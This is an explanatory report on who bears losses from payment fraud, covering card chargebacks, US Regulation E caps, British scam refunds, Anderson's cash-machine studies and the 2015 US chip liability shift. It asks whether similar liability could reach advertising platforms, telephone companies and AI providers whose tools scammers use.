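# Making platforms and AI providers pay for AI-enabled scams: what fraud liability rules in payments have achieved

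## Who pays for a scam, and why that could change prevention

Fraud liability rules determine who bears the loss when a criminal takes money through a payment system. The law can leave the loss with the victim or move it to a company involved in the payment, such as a bank, a merchant or a card network. For example, a cardholder who disputes a payment can often obtain a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's side. When the United States adopted chip cards, the card networks introduced a liability shift, which assigned losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted the chip, either the merchant's side or the card issuer (the bank that gave the customer the card).

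Such rules compensate victims, and lawmakers usually hope they will also reduce fraud, because a company that pays for fraud has a reason to spend money on stopping it. Economists say that such a company internalises the cost, meaning that it bears a cost that would otherwise fall on others and so takes it into account in its decisions.

Generative AI has brought new companies into the long-running debate over who should pay for scams. Scammers now use cloned voices, synthetic videos of celebrities and machine-written messages, and reach victims through advertising platforms and telephone networks that usually bear none of the loss. Several governments have begun to extend liability to platforms and telephone companies. Whether that would reduce fraud, and whether it could work for AI providers, depends first on what each type of company can detect and stop.

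### From a synthetic advertisement to a mule account

An invented but fairly typical case begins when a retired teacher sees a video advertisement on social media in which a famous investor recommends a trading scheme. A scammer made the video with AI tools. The teacher clicks, joins a chat group, speaks to an "adviser", and over two months sends £30,000 by bank transfer to accounts that the adviser names. *Scamplified* (Winters, 2025), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, describes a real victim in Texas who put more than $10,000 into a scheme after seeing a convincing fake of Elon Musk. The later stages follow a pattern described in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly count of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The scammers move the conversation to a messaging app, show the victim fake profits to encourage larger payments, and demand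 taxes and fees when the victim tries to withdraw money.

The synthetic video may come from a model provider, a company that develops or offers a generative AI system. The provider can see the customer's account, the voice sample and the script. It could ask for proof that the speaker consented, refuse to imitate well-known people and keep records that link a recording to a customer. Winters found, however, that most voice-cloning services do not check identity or consent. At this point nobody has lost anything, and the script for a fake investment pitch can look much like a real one. The scammer can also avoid providers by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

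The advertising platform sees much more, including the advertiser's payment details, the advertisement itself, the website behind the link and any complaints from users. It also earns a fee for showing the advertisement. It can check who an advertiser is before the advertisements run (advertiser verification) and screen their content. Banks hold information that would help with the screening. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which a major platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements when it used shared intelligence. UK Finance is the trade body of British banks and has an interest in showing that platforms could do more, but the result is at least plausible, because a bank learns which websites took its customers' money and a platform doesn't have that information on its own.

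If the scammer had instead phoned with a clone of a grandchild's voice begging for bail money, a telephone company would have been in the platform's position. Winters reports that a parent sent $1,500 after a call that appeared to come from a daughter's phone. A telephone company knows where a call entered the system, how many others came from the same source and often whether the displayed number is false, though not what the caller is saying. American agencies have used this information to trace illegal calls to the internet telephone companies that let them into the country. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that it had sent warning letters to more than 30 of these companies. In Britain, mobile networks also pass real-time warning signals to banks.

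When the victim makes the payment, the sending firm (the victim's bank or other payment firm) sees a new payee and an amount that may be unusual. It can show a warning, delay the transfer or refuse it. Warnings work best when the victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier and a criminal has swapped the account details, because a check of the payee's name can expose the swap. They work badly on the retired teacher, who trusts the adviser. UK Finance points out that victims of investment scams tend to go ahead despite warnings, and the scams often begin with small payments that look ordinary.

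The receiving firm holds the account the money goes to. This is usually a mule account, which criminals use to receive or pass on stolen money. The firm checks the account holder's identity when the account is opened, but AI has made this harder because criminals now use deepfakes to open accounts. The firm can also see money arrive from strangers and leave within minutes, and it can freeze what is left. Money that leaves a mule account often moves into cryptocurrency, where it is much less likely to be recovered.

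Winters calls the whole set of companies the "scam stack". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) adds more layers for scams that arrive by text message, including data brokers, website hosts, domain name sellers and bulk texting services. None of these companies sees the whole crime. The platform may suspect the advertisement and the bank may suspect the payment, but unless they share information, each has only a weak suspicion, and acting on weak suspicions means annoying many honest customers.

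### Who bears the loss by default

The law treats the teacher's loss very differently from a loss from a stolen card. An unauthorised payment is one made without the account holder's consent, for example with a stolen card or login details. In an authorised push payment scam, a scammer deceives the victim into sending the money, usually by bank transfer.

Scammers can use AI for either kind of fraud. A scammer who plays a customer's cloned voice to a bank's telephone security system and empties the account has made an unauthorised payment. If the scammer plays the same voice to the customer's mother and she transfers money, the payment is authorised. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a victim reads out a one-time passcode that the criminal then uses.

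Payment firms usually bear the loss from unauthorised payments. UK Finance reports that British banks refund almost all card fraud cases. American federal law limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised electronic transfer if the customer reports it in time, but it gives no general right to a refund for a transfer the customer chose to make. In Europe, customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to fraud on bank transfers in 2024, mainly because of scams that tricked them into paying, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). Their share of card fraud losses was 38%, but it ranged from 12% to more than 87% depending on the country, according to a summary of the same data by the law firm PwC Legal. The firm suggests that the share may vary because countries interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" differently.

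Britain is the main exception for scams. Refunds have been mandatory there in many cases since October 2024, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025).

Neither default rule makes the advertising platform, the telephone company or the model provider bear any of the loss. In the United States, a platform can also rely on Section 230, the statute that generally protects online services from liability for content that others supply. A platform may still lose users or face regulatory action if scams become too common, but the £30,000 loss falls only on the victim or, where refund rules apply, the payment firm.

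### How much people lose, and how much of it involves AI

Official loss totals are large and hard to compare. The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. About $17.7 billion of this was fraud that relied on the internet or other technology, and investment scams made up $8.6 billion. The FTC, the main American consumer protection agency, counted $15.9 billion in reported fraud losses for the same year. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI.

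Both totals also miss most victims. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Adjusting for this, it estimated that the true loss in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, against reported losses of a little over $12 billion. With an adjustment that large, the estimate depends mostly on the assumptions behind it. Bagdoyan (2026) testified for Congress's audit office, in *Consumer Protection*, that the United States has no single official estimate, partly because its agencies have never agreed on what counts as a scam.

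British figures come from payment firms rather than complaints, so they are more complete for the payments they cover. Criminals took £1.28 billion in 2025. Losses from unauthorised payments fell by 5% to £703.4 million, while losses from authorised push payment scams rose by 19% to £576.4 million, of which victims got back £354.3 million. Card fraud is a small share of spending and has shrunk, from 8.4 pence per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7 pence in 2025.

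Very little of any of these totals can be traced to AI. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints in 2025 as AI-related, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of those AI-related losses. Victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to cloned-voice "distress" calls, probably the best-known AI scam.

The FBI thinks the $893 million figure is too low. It points out that losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, and takes this as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. Some surely do not, since a good voice clone goes unnoticed. But the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the $8.6 billion in all investment losses would look the same if most investment scams made no important use of AI, so it does not show that the count is too low. The count could also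 be too high, because a complaint can mention AI even when AI made no difference to the outcome.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. Its estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so the group seems to have scaled up the same complaints to account for underreporting. If so, its estimate adds no independent evidence about AI's share.

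*The Patterns of Digital Deception* (Dickinson, 2024), a law review article, argues that the new danger in technology-powered scams is efficiency, and that the technology has no special power to deceive. Confidence tricks tailored to one victim and cheap tricks aimed at thousands are both ancient. Digital tools let scammers do both at once, because designing and aiming one more personalised scam costs almost nothing. This fits well with the FBI's account of investment scams, in which scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the person reading them. It also fits Georgetown Law's list of uses, most of which (clean grammar, fake websites, many chats at once, automatic account creation) save labour that scammers used to do by hand or hire.

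Voice and video cloning is the hardest case for Dickinson's view. Winters recounts that the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after criminals imitated its finance chief and other colleagues in a video meeting. It is hard to see how a gang could have done that ten years ago at any price. But losses from impersonation are not rising everywhere, as one would expect if convincing impersonation were now the main cause of fraud. In Britain they fell in 2025 to the lowest level in a series that starts in 2020, while losses to investment, purchase and romance scams reached record highs. In the United States, reported losses to imposters nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, to $3.5 billion, according to the FTC (2026). British banks have worked hard to stop impersonation scams, which could be hiding an effect of AI. On present evidence, Dickinson's view seems to hold for most of the money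 lost, though not for some of the most alarming cases.

Where liability could help depends partly on how AI changes scams. If AI mainly makes ordinary scams cheaper to run, a rule aimed at advertisements or payments would cover scams with and without AI, while a rule aimed at model providers would cover only those in which AI made a difference.

### Why charge someone other than the scammer

Scammers are usually out of reach, though they are the obvious people to hold liable. The FBI attributes much cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. The FTC told Congress that the threat of a civil lawsuit will not always deter someone already willing to commit crimes, that gathering evidence abroad is slow and expensive, and that many foreign courts will not enforce a judgment that includes civil penalties. It has filed about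 150 cross-border cases in two decades, but received 3 million fraud reports in 2025 alone. Private lawsuits are no more effective against scammers who move quickly or operate from another country, whom Dickinson calls "fly-by-nighters".

The standard economic argument about who should bear a loss comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he proposed that accident law should aim to minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of avoiding them. It follows that a loss should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, regardless of blame. A bank that has done nothing wrong may still be the right party to pay if paying leads it to install a check that costs less than the fraud it stops.

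Reinier Kraakman, another American legal scholar, applied similar reasoning to third parties in a 1986 article on "gatekeepers", meaning people or firms that can block wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with it. Kraakman thought gatekeepers should be liable only if ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to step in. Gatekeepers must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even when wrongdoers try to get around them, and the law must be able to make them do so at reasonable cost. Ordinary penalties plainly fail to deter scammers. Whether the other conditions hold for platforms and banks depends on the evidence. It is doubtful that model providers can stop scams reliably, because a scammer turned away by one voice-cloning company can try another or download an open-weight model.

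The FTC already acts on a similar theory. It prioritizes pursuing American companies that unlawfully help foreign schemes, and in 2025 the payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million over its alleged dealings with tech-support scammers in Cyprus. Schiffrin and Marwick, who surveyed regulation of deepfake fraud around the world, also want responsibility to move from individuals to institutions. Banks agree, but want other industries included. UK Finance complains that banks are the only sector that must reimburse customers, although 66% of authorised push payment cases begin online and another 17% through telecommunications. By value, the shares are 32% and 28%. Both sets of figures are based on what victims told their banks. They also don't show which companies could stop scams at the lowest cost, because that depends on the cost and effect of each company's measures.

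Dickinson objects to one version of the idea, general restrictions on digital tools, because they raise costs and lower quality for every honest user, and scammers are likely to ignore them. The objection is strongest against bans and technical mandates. Liability for actual losses lets a company choose its own precautions, but a nervous company may turn away legitimate customers, a real harm that fraud statistics don't count.

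A legislator who accepts the general argument must then choose a standard of liability. Strict liability makes a company pay for a loss even if it was careful, while fault-based liability makes it pay only if it broke a duty or failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability gives the company a reason to look for any precaution that saves it more than it costs, including ones that no regulator has thought of. Fault-based liability is easier to defend as fair, but someone has to decide what reasonable care requires, and a company that has met the standard has no further financial reason to improve. The legislator can also grant recourse, the right of a party that has refunded a victim to recover the money from another party. The victim can then get a refund from the bank straight away, and the bank can seek repayment from the platform afterwards.

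### A worked example with a bank and a platform

Suppose scams cost a group of customers £1,000,000 a year. A bank can cut the losses by 30% with a measure that costs £80,000. A platform can cut them by 40% with a measure that costs £50,000. The effects multiply, so if both act, 70% of 60% of the original loss remains, or £420,000. Each company spends on prevention only when doing so reduces its own total bill. The cost to society is the remaining losses plus the spending on prevention.

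| Who bears the loss | Who acts | Remaining fraud | Prevention | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Neither | £1,000,000 | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| Bank | Bank | £700,000 | £80,000 | £780,000 |
| Platform | Platform | £600,000 | £50,000 | £650,000 |
| Bank 50%, platform 50% | Both | £420,000 | £130,000 | £550,000 |
| Bank 30%, platform 70% | Platform | £600,000 | £50,000 | £650,000 |

When victims bear the whole loss, neither the bank nor the platform gains by preventing scams. Charging only the bank is an improvement, but the platform's cheaper and more effective measure goes unused. Charging only the platform is better still, as Calabresi's rule implies, but the bank then has no reason to take its own worthwhile measure.

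The last two rows need explaining. Once the platform has acted, £600,000 of fraud remains, and the bank's measure would remove £180,000 of it. A bank that bears half the loss saves £90,000 by spending £80,000, so it acts. A bank that bears 30% would save only £54,000, so it doesn't act, and the total cost is £100,000 higher. Splitting a loss can weaken incentives because each company pays the full cost of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit. In this example, both companies act as long as the bank's share is between about 45% and 82%. A legislator would need to know the costs and effects of both measures to find that range, and in practice nobody knows them very well.

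Recourse gives the same result as a direct split. If the bank refunds every victim and recovers half from the platform, both act and the total is again £550,000, before legal fees. A fault-based rule can also produce this result. If the law requires both measures, a company that omits its own could be made to pay for all the remaining fraud when the other has complied. Complying would then cost the bank £80,000, compared with £600,000 for not complying, and the platform £50,000, compared with £700,000, so both would comply. No one has to work out the right shares under this rule, but the regulator has to choose the right measures, and victims bear the remaining £420,000 in losses.

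Two complications could change these results. One is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Customers who expect a refund might check less before they pay, or invent claims. Early evidence on invented claims was reassuring. *Liability and Computer Security*, by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, reported that American banks, which had to refund disputed cash machine withdrawals, lost only about $15,000 a year each to customers' false claims. British bankers in the 1990s predicted a very large number of such claims if their banks had to do the same. Refunds might have a different effect on how careful customers are about scams. In the example, an equal split would still cost less in total than leaving victims to pay unless carelessness more than doubled the starting losses, to about £2.07 million.

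The other complication is displacement, the movement of fraud to payment types, countries or tools that a rule does not cover. The two measures together prevent £580,000 of fraud. If half of that reappeared on another platform or through another kind of payment, the true total would be £840,000 instead of £550,000, and the bank's and platform's own records would not show the difference. Fraud could move to cryptocurrency, an obvious alternative because a bank refund rule that covers only transfers between bank accounts does not cover it. Complaints to the FBI involving cryptocurrency already account for $11.4 billion in losses, more than half of the reported total.

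## Card chargebacks and disputed cash machine withdrawals

Since 1970, US federal law has limited what customers can lose to stolen cards, so cards provide one of the longest records of how companies behave when they have to pay for fraud. The card networks' contracts divide most of the remaining losses between banks and merchants.

### What a cardholder can lose

Under the federal statute (OpenJurist, *15 USC 1643*), a credit card holder can lose at most $50 to unauthorised use, and nothing to any such use after the card issuer has been told. The official text on GovInfo also puts the burden of proof on the card issuer, so a bank that thinks the customer made the purchase has to prove it.

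Debit cards, cash machine withdrawals and other electronic transfers come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E. Under these rules, the cap on the customer's liability depends on how quickly the customer reports the theft. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sets out three tiers of liability for a lost or stolen card.

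| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card is missing | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first theft | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 as above, plus everything the thief takes between day 60 and the report |

In one of Benton's examples, a customer learns on 1 January that a card is missing but doesn't report it. The thief takes $100 the next day and $600 four days later. The bank sends a statement on 30 January, the thief takes another $400 on 10 April, and the customer reports the theft on 11 April. The customer bears $50 of the first theft, $450 of the second and all of the third, a total of $900 out of $1,100. But the bank can charge the customer for the later thefts only if it shows that a prompt report would have stopped them.

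Carelessness does not raise these caps, so a customer who writes the PIN on the card has the same protection as one who memorises it. The card networks' own rules usually reduce the customer's share of the loss to zero. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* explains that Congress treated a fraudulent transfer like a mistake in the bank's own books, which the bank corrects at its own cost. The law gives customers a financial reason only to report theft quickly. That seems sensible, since checking a statement takes little effort and the bank can't do it for them.

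European law gives more weight to carelessness, but the bank must still refund first. In October 2026 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a Polish woman who lost about €700 after typing her login details into a copy of her bank's website. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) explains that the bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day, even if it thought she had been grossly negligent. It could then try to recover the money from her, but would have to prove the negligence. A bank may withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports its suspicion to the authorities.

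### From a dispute to the merchant's loss

Suppose a thief uses a stolen credit card number to order $200 headphones from an online shop. The cardholder disputes the charge, and the card issuer credits the $200 back, usually provisionally. The issuer then sends a chargeback through the card network, with a code for the reason, and takes $200 from the merchant's bank. That bank takes the money from the merchant and usually adds a fee.

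The merchant can accept the loss or contest it with evidence, such as proof of delivery to the cardholder's home or earlier undisputed orders from the same device. If the issuer rejects the evidence and neither side gives way, the network decides the case and charges the loser for doing so. In this example the headphones went to a stranger's address, so the merchant has nothing useful to send. It has lost the headphones, the $200 and the fee. (The card issuer often bears the loss when a thief uses a card in a physical shop, under rules that changed with chip cards.)

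This gives the merchant a reason to check orders before shipping them. If the headphones cost the shop $160 and the dispute fee is $20, a genuine order earns $40 and a fraudulent one loses $180. Shipping is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is below 40/220, or about 18%. The merchant will refuse an order it thinks is 20% likely to be fraudulent, even though four out of five such orders are genuine. It makes this decision based on its own profits and losses, and ignores the trouble a refusal causes an honest customer.

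The same calculation gives a very different result for a company that sells a $200 software download, because an extra copy costs almost nothing. The company loses only the $20 fee on a fraudulent order, so it gains on average by accepting any order with less than a 91% chance of fraud. Cardholders and card issuers have to deal with the resulting disputes.

Card networks try to correct this with penalties for merchants that have too many disputes. From April 2026, Visa classes a merchant in the United States, Canada, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region as "excessive" when disputes and fraud reports reach 1.5% of its transactions (Visa, 2025). The limit, previously 2.2%, applies only to merchants with more than 1,500 disputes and fraud reports, according to the payment processor Checkout.com (*What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*). The penalty is $8 for each dispute or fraud report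 (Checkout.com, *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*). A merchant with 1,600 disputes and fraud reports among 100,000 transactions would therefore generate $12,800 in penalties.

Visa charges the merchant's bank, which may pass the cost on, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*. Visa also applies a stricter limit to all of a bank's merchants combined, which gives the bank a reason to drop the worst ones. The threat of being dropped probably matters more than the $8 charge, which would lower the software company's break-even point only from 91% to 88%. Visa's earlier programme charged more per dispute. Chase (2022) told merchants to expect to pay $50 for each dispute once penalties began, plus a monthly review fee of $25,000 if the problem lasted long enough.

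### Screening, false disputes and refused orders

Online merchants screen orders, for example by comparing delivery addresses and checking whether a device has placed suspicious orders before. It is hard to measure how much of this screening is due to chargebacks, because almost every online merchant takes cards on similar terms, which leaves few merchants without chargeback liability to compare them with. British card fraud has fallen since 2016, as one would expect if liability worked, but banks and networks added checks of their own over the same years, so the fall doesn't show how much merchants' liability contributed.

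The costs are harder to measure than to identify. Some customers receive what they ordered and dispute the charge anyway. The trade calls this "friendly fraud", though the label can also cover honest mistakes, such as a parent not recognising a child's purchase. Seamless Chex's *2026 Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program Guide* attributes to Visa an estimate that such cases make up roughly 75% of all disputes, but I would not rely on this number.

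 The company sells payment services to merchants, and the penalty thresholds in its guide contradict Visa's own fact sheet.

Even a much lower figure would contrast with the $15,000 a year that false claims about cash machines cost the average American bank around 1990. One likely reason is that the bank judging a cash machine claim also paid any refund, and could put a camera on the machine. With an online purchase, the card issuer judges the claim first and the merchant usually pays. Any rule that lets a bank refund a scam victim and recover the money from someone else could similarly weaken the bank's checks on claims.

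### Cash machines in Britain and America

In the early 1990s, American banks usually had to pay for disputed cash machine withdrawals and British banks usually did not. Anderson compared the two countries to see how this difference affected security.

Anderson traces the American position to Judd v Citibank. Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals, and Citibank answered that she must have made them. The judge held that the bank could not rely on the claim that its systems were infallible, because no customer could disprove it. Since then, he writes, an American bank has had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it can prove that the customer attempted fraud. This slightly overstates Regulation E, which leaves part of the loss with customers who report late. British banks told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had used the card.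 A new code of practice formally put the burden of proof on the banks, but they considered it met once they had stated that their computers were working and that they knew of no fraud at that time and place.

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) collected cases of cash machine fraud. Most exploited mistakes in design or administration, and few involved code-breaking. In Hastings, a bank clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank did not believe the customer, and discovered the thief only because he felt guilty and confessed. At a Scottish bank, a maintenance engineer fitted a cash machine with a small computer that recorded account numbers and PINs, then made counterfeit cards. Another bank stopped requiring two members of staff to control unissued cards and PINs. Its losses rose tenfold, and the managers who knew kept quiet to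 protect their careers.

Anderson argues that blaming customers made such failures more likely. Staff are more willing to steal when they know that the bank will probably dismiss the victim's complaint. A bank that dismisses complaints also fails to keep central records of them, so it cannot see patterns of fraud. When one bank had a policeman prosecuted for disputing £460 of withdrawals, the trial revealed that customers were disputing another 150 to 200 transactions, none of which the bank had investigated. In 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two in three million transactions. Under pressure from lawsuits, the banks later admitted to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed that the true rate was about one in 10,000.

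Anderson found that American banks spent less than British banks on the equipment that protected PINs, the opposite of what the liability rules would suggest. British banks used hardware security modules, which are sealed computers that stop a bank's own programmers from seeing PINs, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. At least 1,000 American banks did their own processing, but only 300 processing centres had installed the modules by late 1990.

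According to Anderson, British banks bought the modules largely so that they could cite them when fighting customers' claims. American banks could gain only the security itself, which they generally thought was not worth the price. In riskier areas such as New York and Los Angeles, they installed cameras instead, which helped to resolve disputes. If he is right, liability affected what banks bought more than how much they spent, and a rise in security spending is weak evidence that a liability rule is working.

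Anderson's evidence is a collection of cases and a comparison of two countries. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature. He did this work as an expert for hundreds of plaintiffs suing British banks, and the cases that reached him were ones in which something had gone badly wrong. They show that banks blamed innocent customers, but not how often. His count of security modules came from salesmen, and he gives no fraud rates that would allow a proper comparison of the two countries.

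Other differences could explain at least part of what Anderson found. The United States had about 10,000 banks in the card networks, many of them small, and a security module costs a small bank more per customer. Many banks preferred to buy from IBM, which didn't offer one until 1990. Fraud also depended on technology. Anderson thought Italy had the worst card forgery, at almost 0.5% of cash machine turnover, and attributed this to fake machines and to real ones that did not check withdrawals with a central computer. His evidence supports the claim that banks learned less when they could dismiss complaints, but it doesn't establish that American liability rules reduced fraud.

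In a later example, banks left fraud losses with each other. Anderson reported in *Failures on fraud* (2008) that he and two colleagues had found the most popular British card terminals trivially easy to tamper with, although Visa had certified one of them as secure. A bank that supplied its merchants with cheap terminals saved money immediately, but the losses fell on the many banks whose customers used them. Making banks pay as a group therefore gave each bank little reason to choose better terminals.

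### When a scammer tricks the customer into paying

American customers lose most of this protection if they send the money themselves. Under the regulators' official interpretation, a transfer is unauthorised if a criminal makes it after obtaining the customer's card or login through fraud. Courts have applied this even where the customer handed over access voluntarily, as National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* explains. A bank may therefore have to bear the loss when a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to read out a passcode. But the caps cover only unauthorised transfers, so a payment the customer was tricked into sending may fall outside them, according to a consumer guide on PolicyRisk.

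The Act also gives banks no right to recover refunds from other companies. In one case, scammers persuaded T-Mobile to move customers' telephone numbers to the scammers' phones, which they used to get into accounts at Michigan First, a credit union. ABA Banking Journal reports that Michigan First had to refund the customers and then sued T-Mobile. According to the law firm network ALFA International, the court found no right to recover the money under the Act, whose purpose was to benefit consumers. T-Mobile was arguably in the best position to prevent the thefts, by checking more carefully before it moved a number, but the Act gave it no financial reason to do so.

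The most important current lawsuit concerns wire transfers, which people often use for large sums. Banks have long treated these transfers as exempt from the Act. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank's liability depends on whether it had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith, as Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) explains. That is close to fault-based liability, whereas the Act makes banks pay for unauthorised transfers even if they were careful.

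New York's attorney general sued Citibank over thefts from customers' accounts by online wire transfer, arguing that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, supported this view in its *New York v. Citibank, N.A.* It argued that the Act's wire transfer exemption covers only the movement of money between banks, so the customer's online instruction and the debit from the account remain protected. The trial judge largely accepted that reading in January 2025. A federal court in California disagreed in a case over a $110,000 wire, according to Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies*. Citibank appealed, and *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026) reported that the judges seemed responsive to its arguments at a hearing in April 2026. The appeal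 was still pending in May, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026).

The outcome matters because banks cannot use a contract to reduce a customer's rights under the Act, but have more freedom to set terms where the Act does not apply. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) binds customers, as far as the law permits, to transfers in their name "whether or not authorized", provided the bank acted in good faith and followed the agreement. Even if New York won completely, the ruling would mainly help people whose accounts a criminal had accessed, and would not give people who sent a wire themselves a general right to a refund.

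Consumer groups want Congress to go further. *Fraud in Focus* (2025), testimony from the National Consumer Law Center, argues that sending and receiving firms will do more to protect customers if they share the losses, and offers Britain's mandatory refunds as a model. The proposed Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act would split refunds equally between the two firms. Bank associations replied that this would encourage scams and could lead small banks to restrict accounts, according to Banking Exchange's *Banking associations criticize new legislation for financial scams*. The second objection is plausible because a bank that pays for scams has a reason to avoid customers who look likely to fall for them or to run mule accounts, just as merchants who pay for fraud refuse some good orders.

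The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to making banks liable without fault. *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams* (Singleton, 2026), published on 30 November, questions whether a bank that is not at fault should cover the loss when a scammer tricks a customer into giving access to an account. Singleton's *Recommendations for a Task Force on Payment Scams*, published in October, warned against scapegoating banks and called for coordinated work by banks, telephone companies, social media platforms and police.

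This is a reasonable point about fairness, but Calabresi's argument depends on whether the bank can prevent the loss cheaply, not on who is to blame. The bank often has something useful to check when a criminal logs in from a new device and empties an account. It has less to check when a customer insists on a payment despite warnings, so Singleton's objection is harder to answer in that case.

Victims of such scams have so far had uneven results from courts and regulators. The CFPB sued over an estimated $870 million in losses on the payment network Zelle, then dropped the case in March 2025 (Rust, 2026, *Statement for the Record*). New York brought its own suit against Zelle's operator, alleging more than $1 billion in scams, and a judge allowed it to proceed in July 2026 (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*). *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets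 scammed?* (Place, 2026), published that month, describes a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer who lost $390,000 in a scam involving gold coins and a fake antivirus bill. PNC says it had no obligation to intervene, but a state judge let the customer's suit go forward. A federal judge in New York had recently dismissed a similar claim that Citibank ignored red flags while a romance scammer took nearly $4 million (Law360, *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*).

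## The 2015 chip card liability shift in the United States

In October 2015, the American card networks' liability shift began making merchants without chip terminals pay for many losses from counterfeit cards. Seven years later, nearly nine in ten in-store card payments used a chip, but the rate of in-person debit card fraud had risen on the largest networks.

### How a chip stops a counterfeit card

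The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data for every payment. A thief who reads the stripe once, for example with a device hidden in a cash machine, can copy the data onto a blank card and spend with it. A chip generates a new code for each payment, so a code copied from one payment cannot be used for the next. The technical standard for chip cards is called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

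The chip shows that the card is genuine, but not that the person holding it is the owner. A thief can use a stolen chip card normally unless the terminal requires a PIN. France and Canada introduced chips and PINs together in the 2000s, while most American credit cards got a chip and kept the signature. The chip also doesn't protect online purchases, where the customer only types in the card's details.

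The United States adopted chip cards late. Britain had almost finished switching by 2006, but the American card networks did not announce their plans until 2011 and 2012. By then criminals were moving to the United States because its cards were easier to copy, according to a former Visa executive in *EMV at 10*, a review of the change in the trade magazine Digital Transactions.

### Who paid under the new rule

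The card networks wrote the liability shift into their own rules; no American law required chips. Those rules assigned losses from counterfeit cards used in shops as follows.

| | Merchant has a chip terminal | Merchant has no chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer has issued a chip card | Issuer pays | Merchant pays |
| Issuer has issued only a stripe card | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |

The merchant pays in only one of the four cases, but the rule gave both sides a reason to adopt chip technology. An issuer gains from chip cards whatever the merchant does, because a chip terminal will block most counterfeits and a merchant without one bears the loss. Once most customers carry chip cards, a merchant without a terminal is paying for fraud it could avoid. Before 2015, merchants had little reason to buy terminals because issuers usually bore the loss anyway, and issuers had little reason to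 pay for chips that few American terminals could read.

Rules for stolen cards differed by network. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that Mastercard, American Express and Discover also moved losses from stolen cards to whichever side had weaker security, and counted a chip with a PIN as safer than a chip alone. Visa and the networks that specialise in PIN payments did not, so their issuers kept paying for most stolen cards. Petrol stations had five more years, until at least October 2020, before the shift applied.

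### Adoption, and what it cost merchants

Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that chip payments made up less than 5% of in-person payments by credit card and ordinary debit card in 2015 and nearly 90% in 2022. Prepaid cards reached only 60%. Digital Transactions reported that the overall share was still 63% in 2019. Issuers, merchants and cash machine operators spent an estimated $10.5 billion preparing for the 2015 liability shift, most of it on merchants' terminals.

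Some of this would have happened without the rule, because chip terminals often accept contactless payments too, which became popular during the Covid pandemic. But the first year offers a rough comparison, because petrol stations were exempt. Hayashi and colleagues collected records from companies that process card payments for merchants, for the years starting in October 2013 and October 2015. The figures below are for the later year and cover Visa and Mastercard payments made without a PIN. A basis point is 0.01%, so a loss of 10 basis points is 10 cents per $100 spent.

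| Type of merchant | Merchants' fraud losses on stripe payments (basis points) | Share of in-person spending by chip |
|---|---|---|
| Department, discount and clothing stores | 25.43 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | 12.56 | 46% |
| Airlines, hotels and car rental | 8.96 | 18% |
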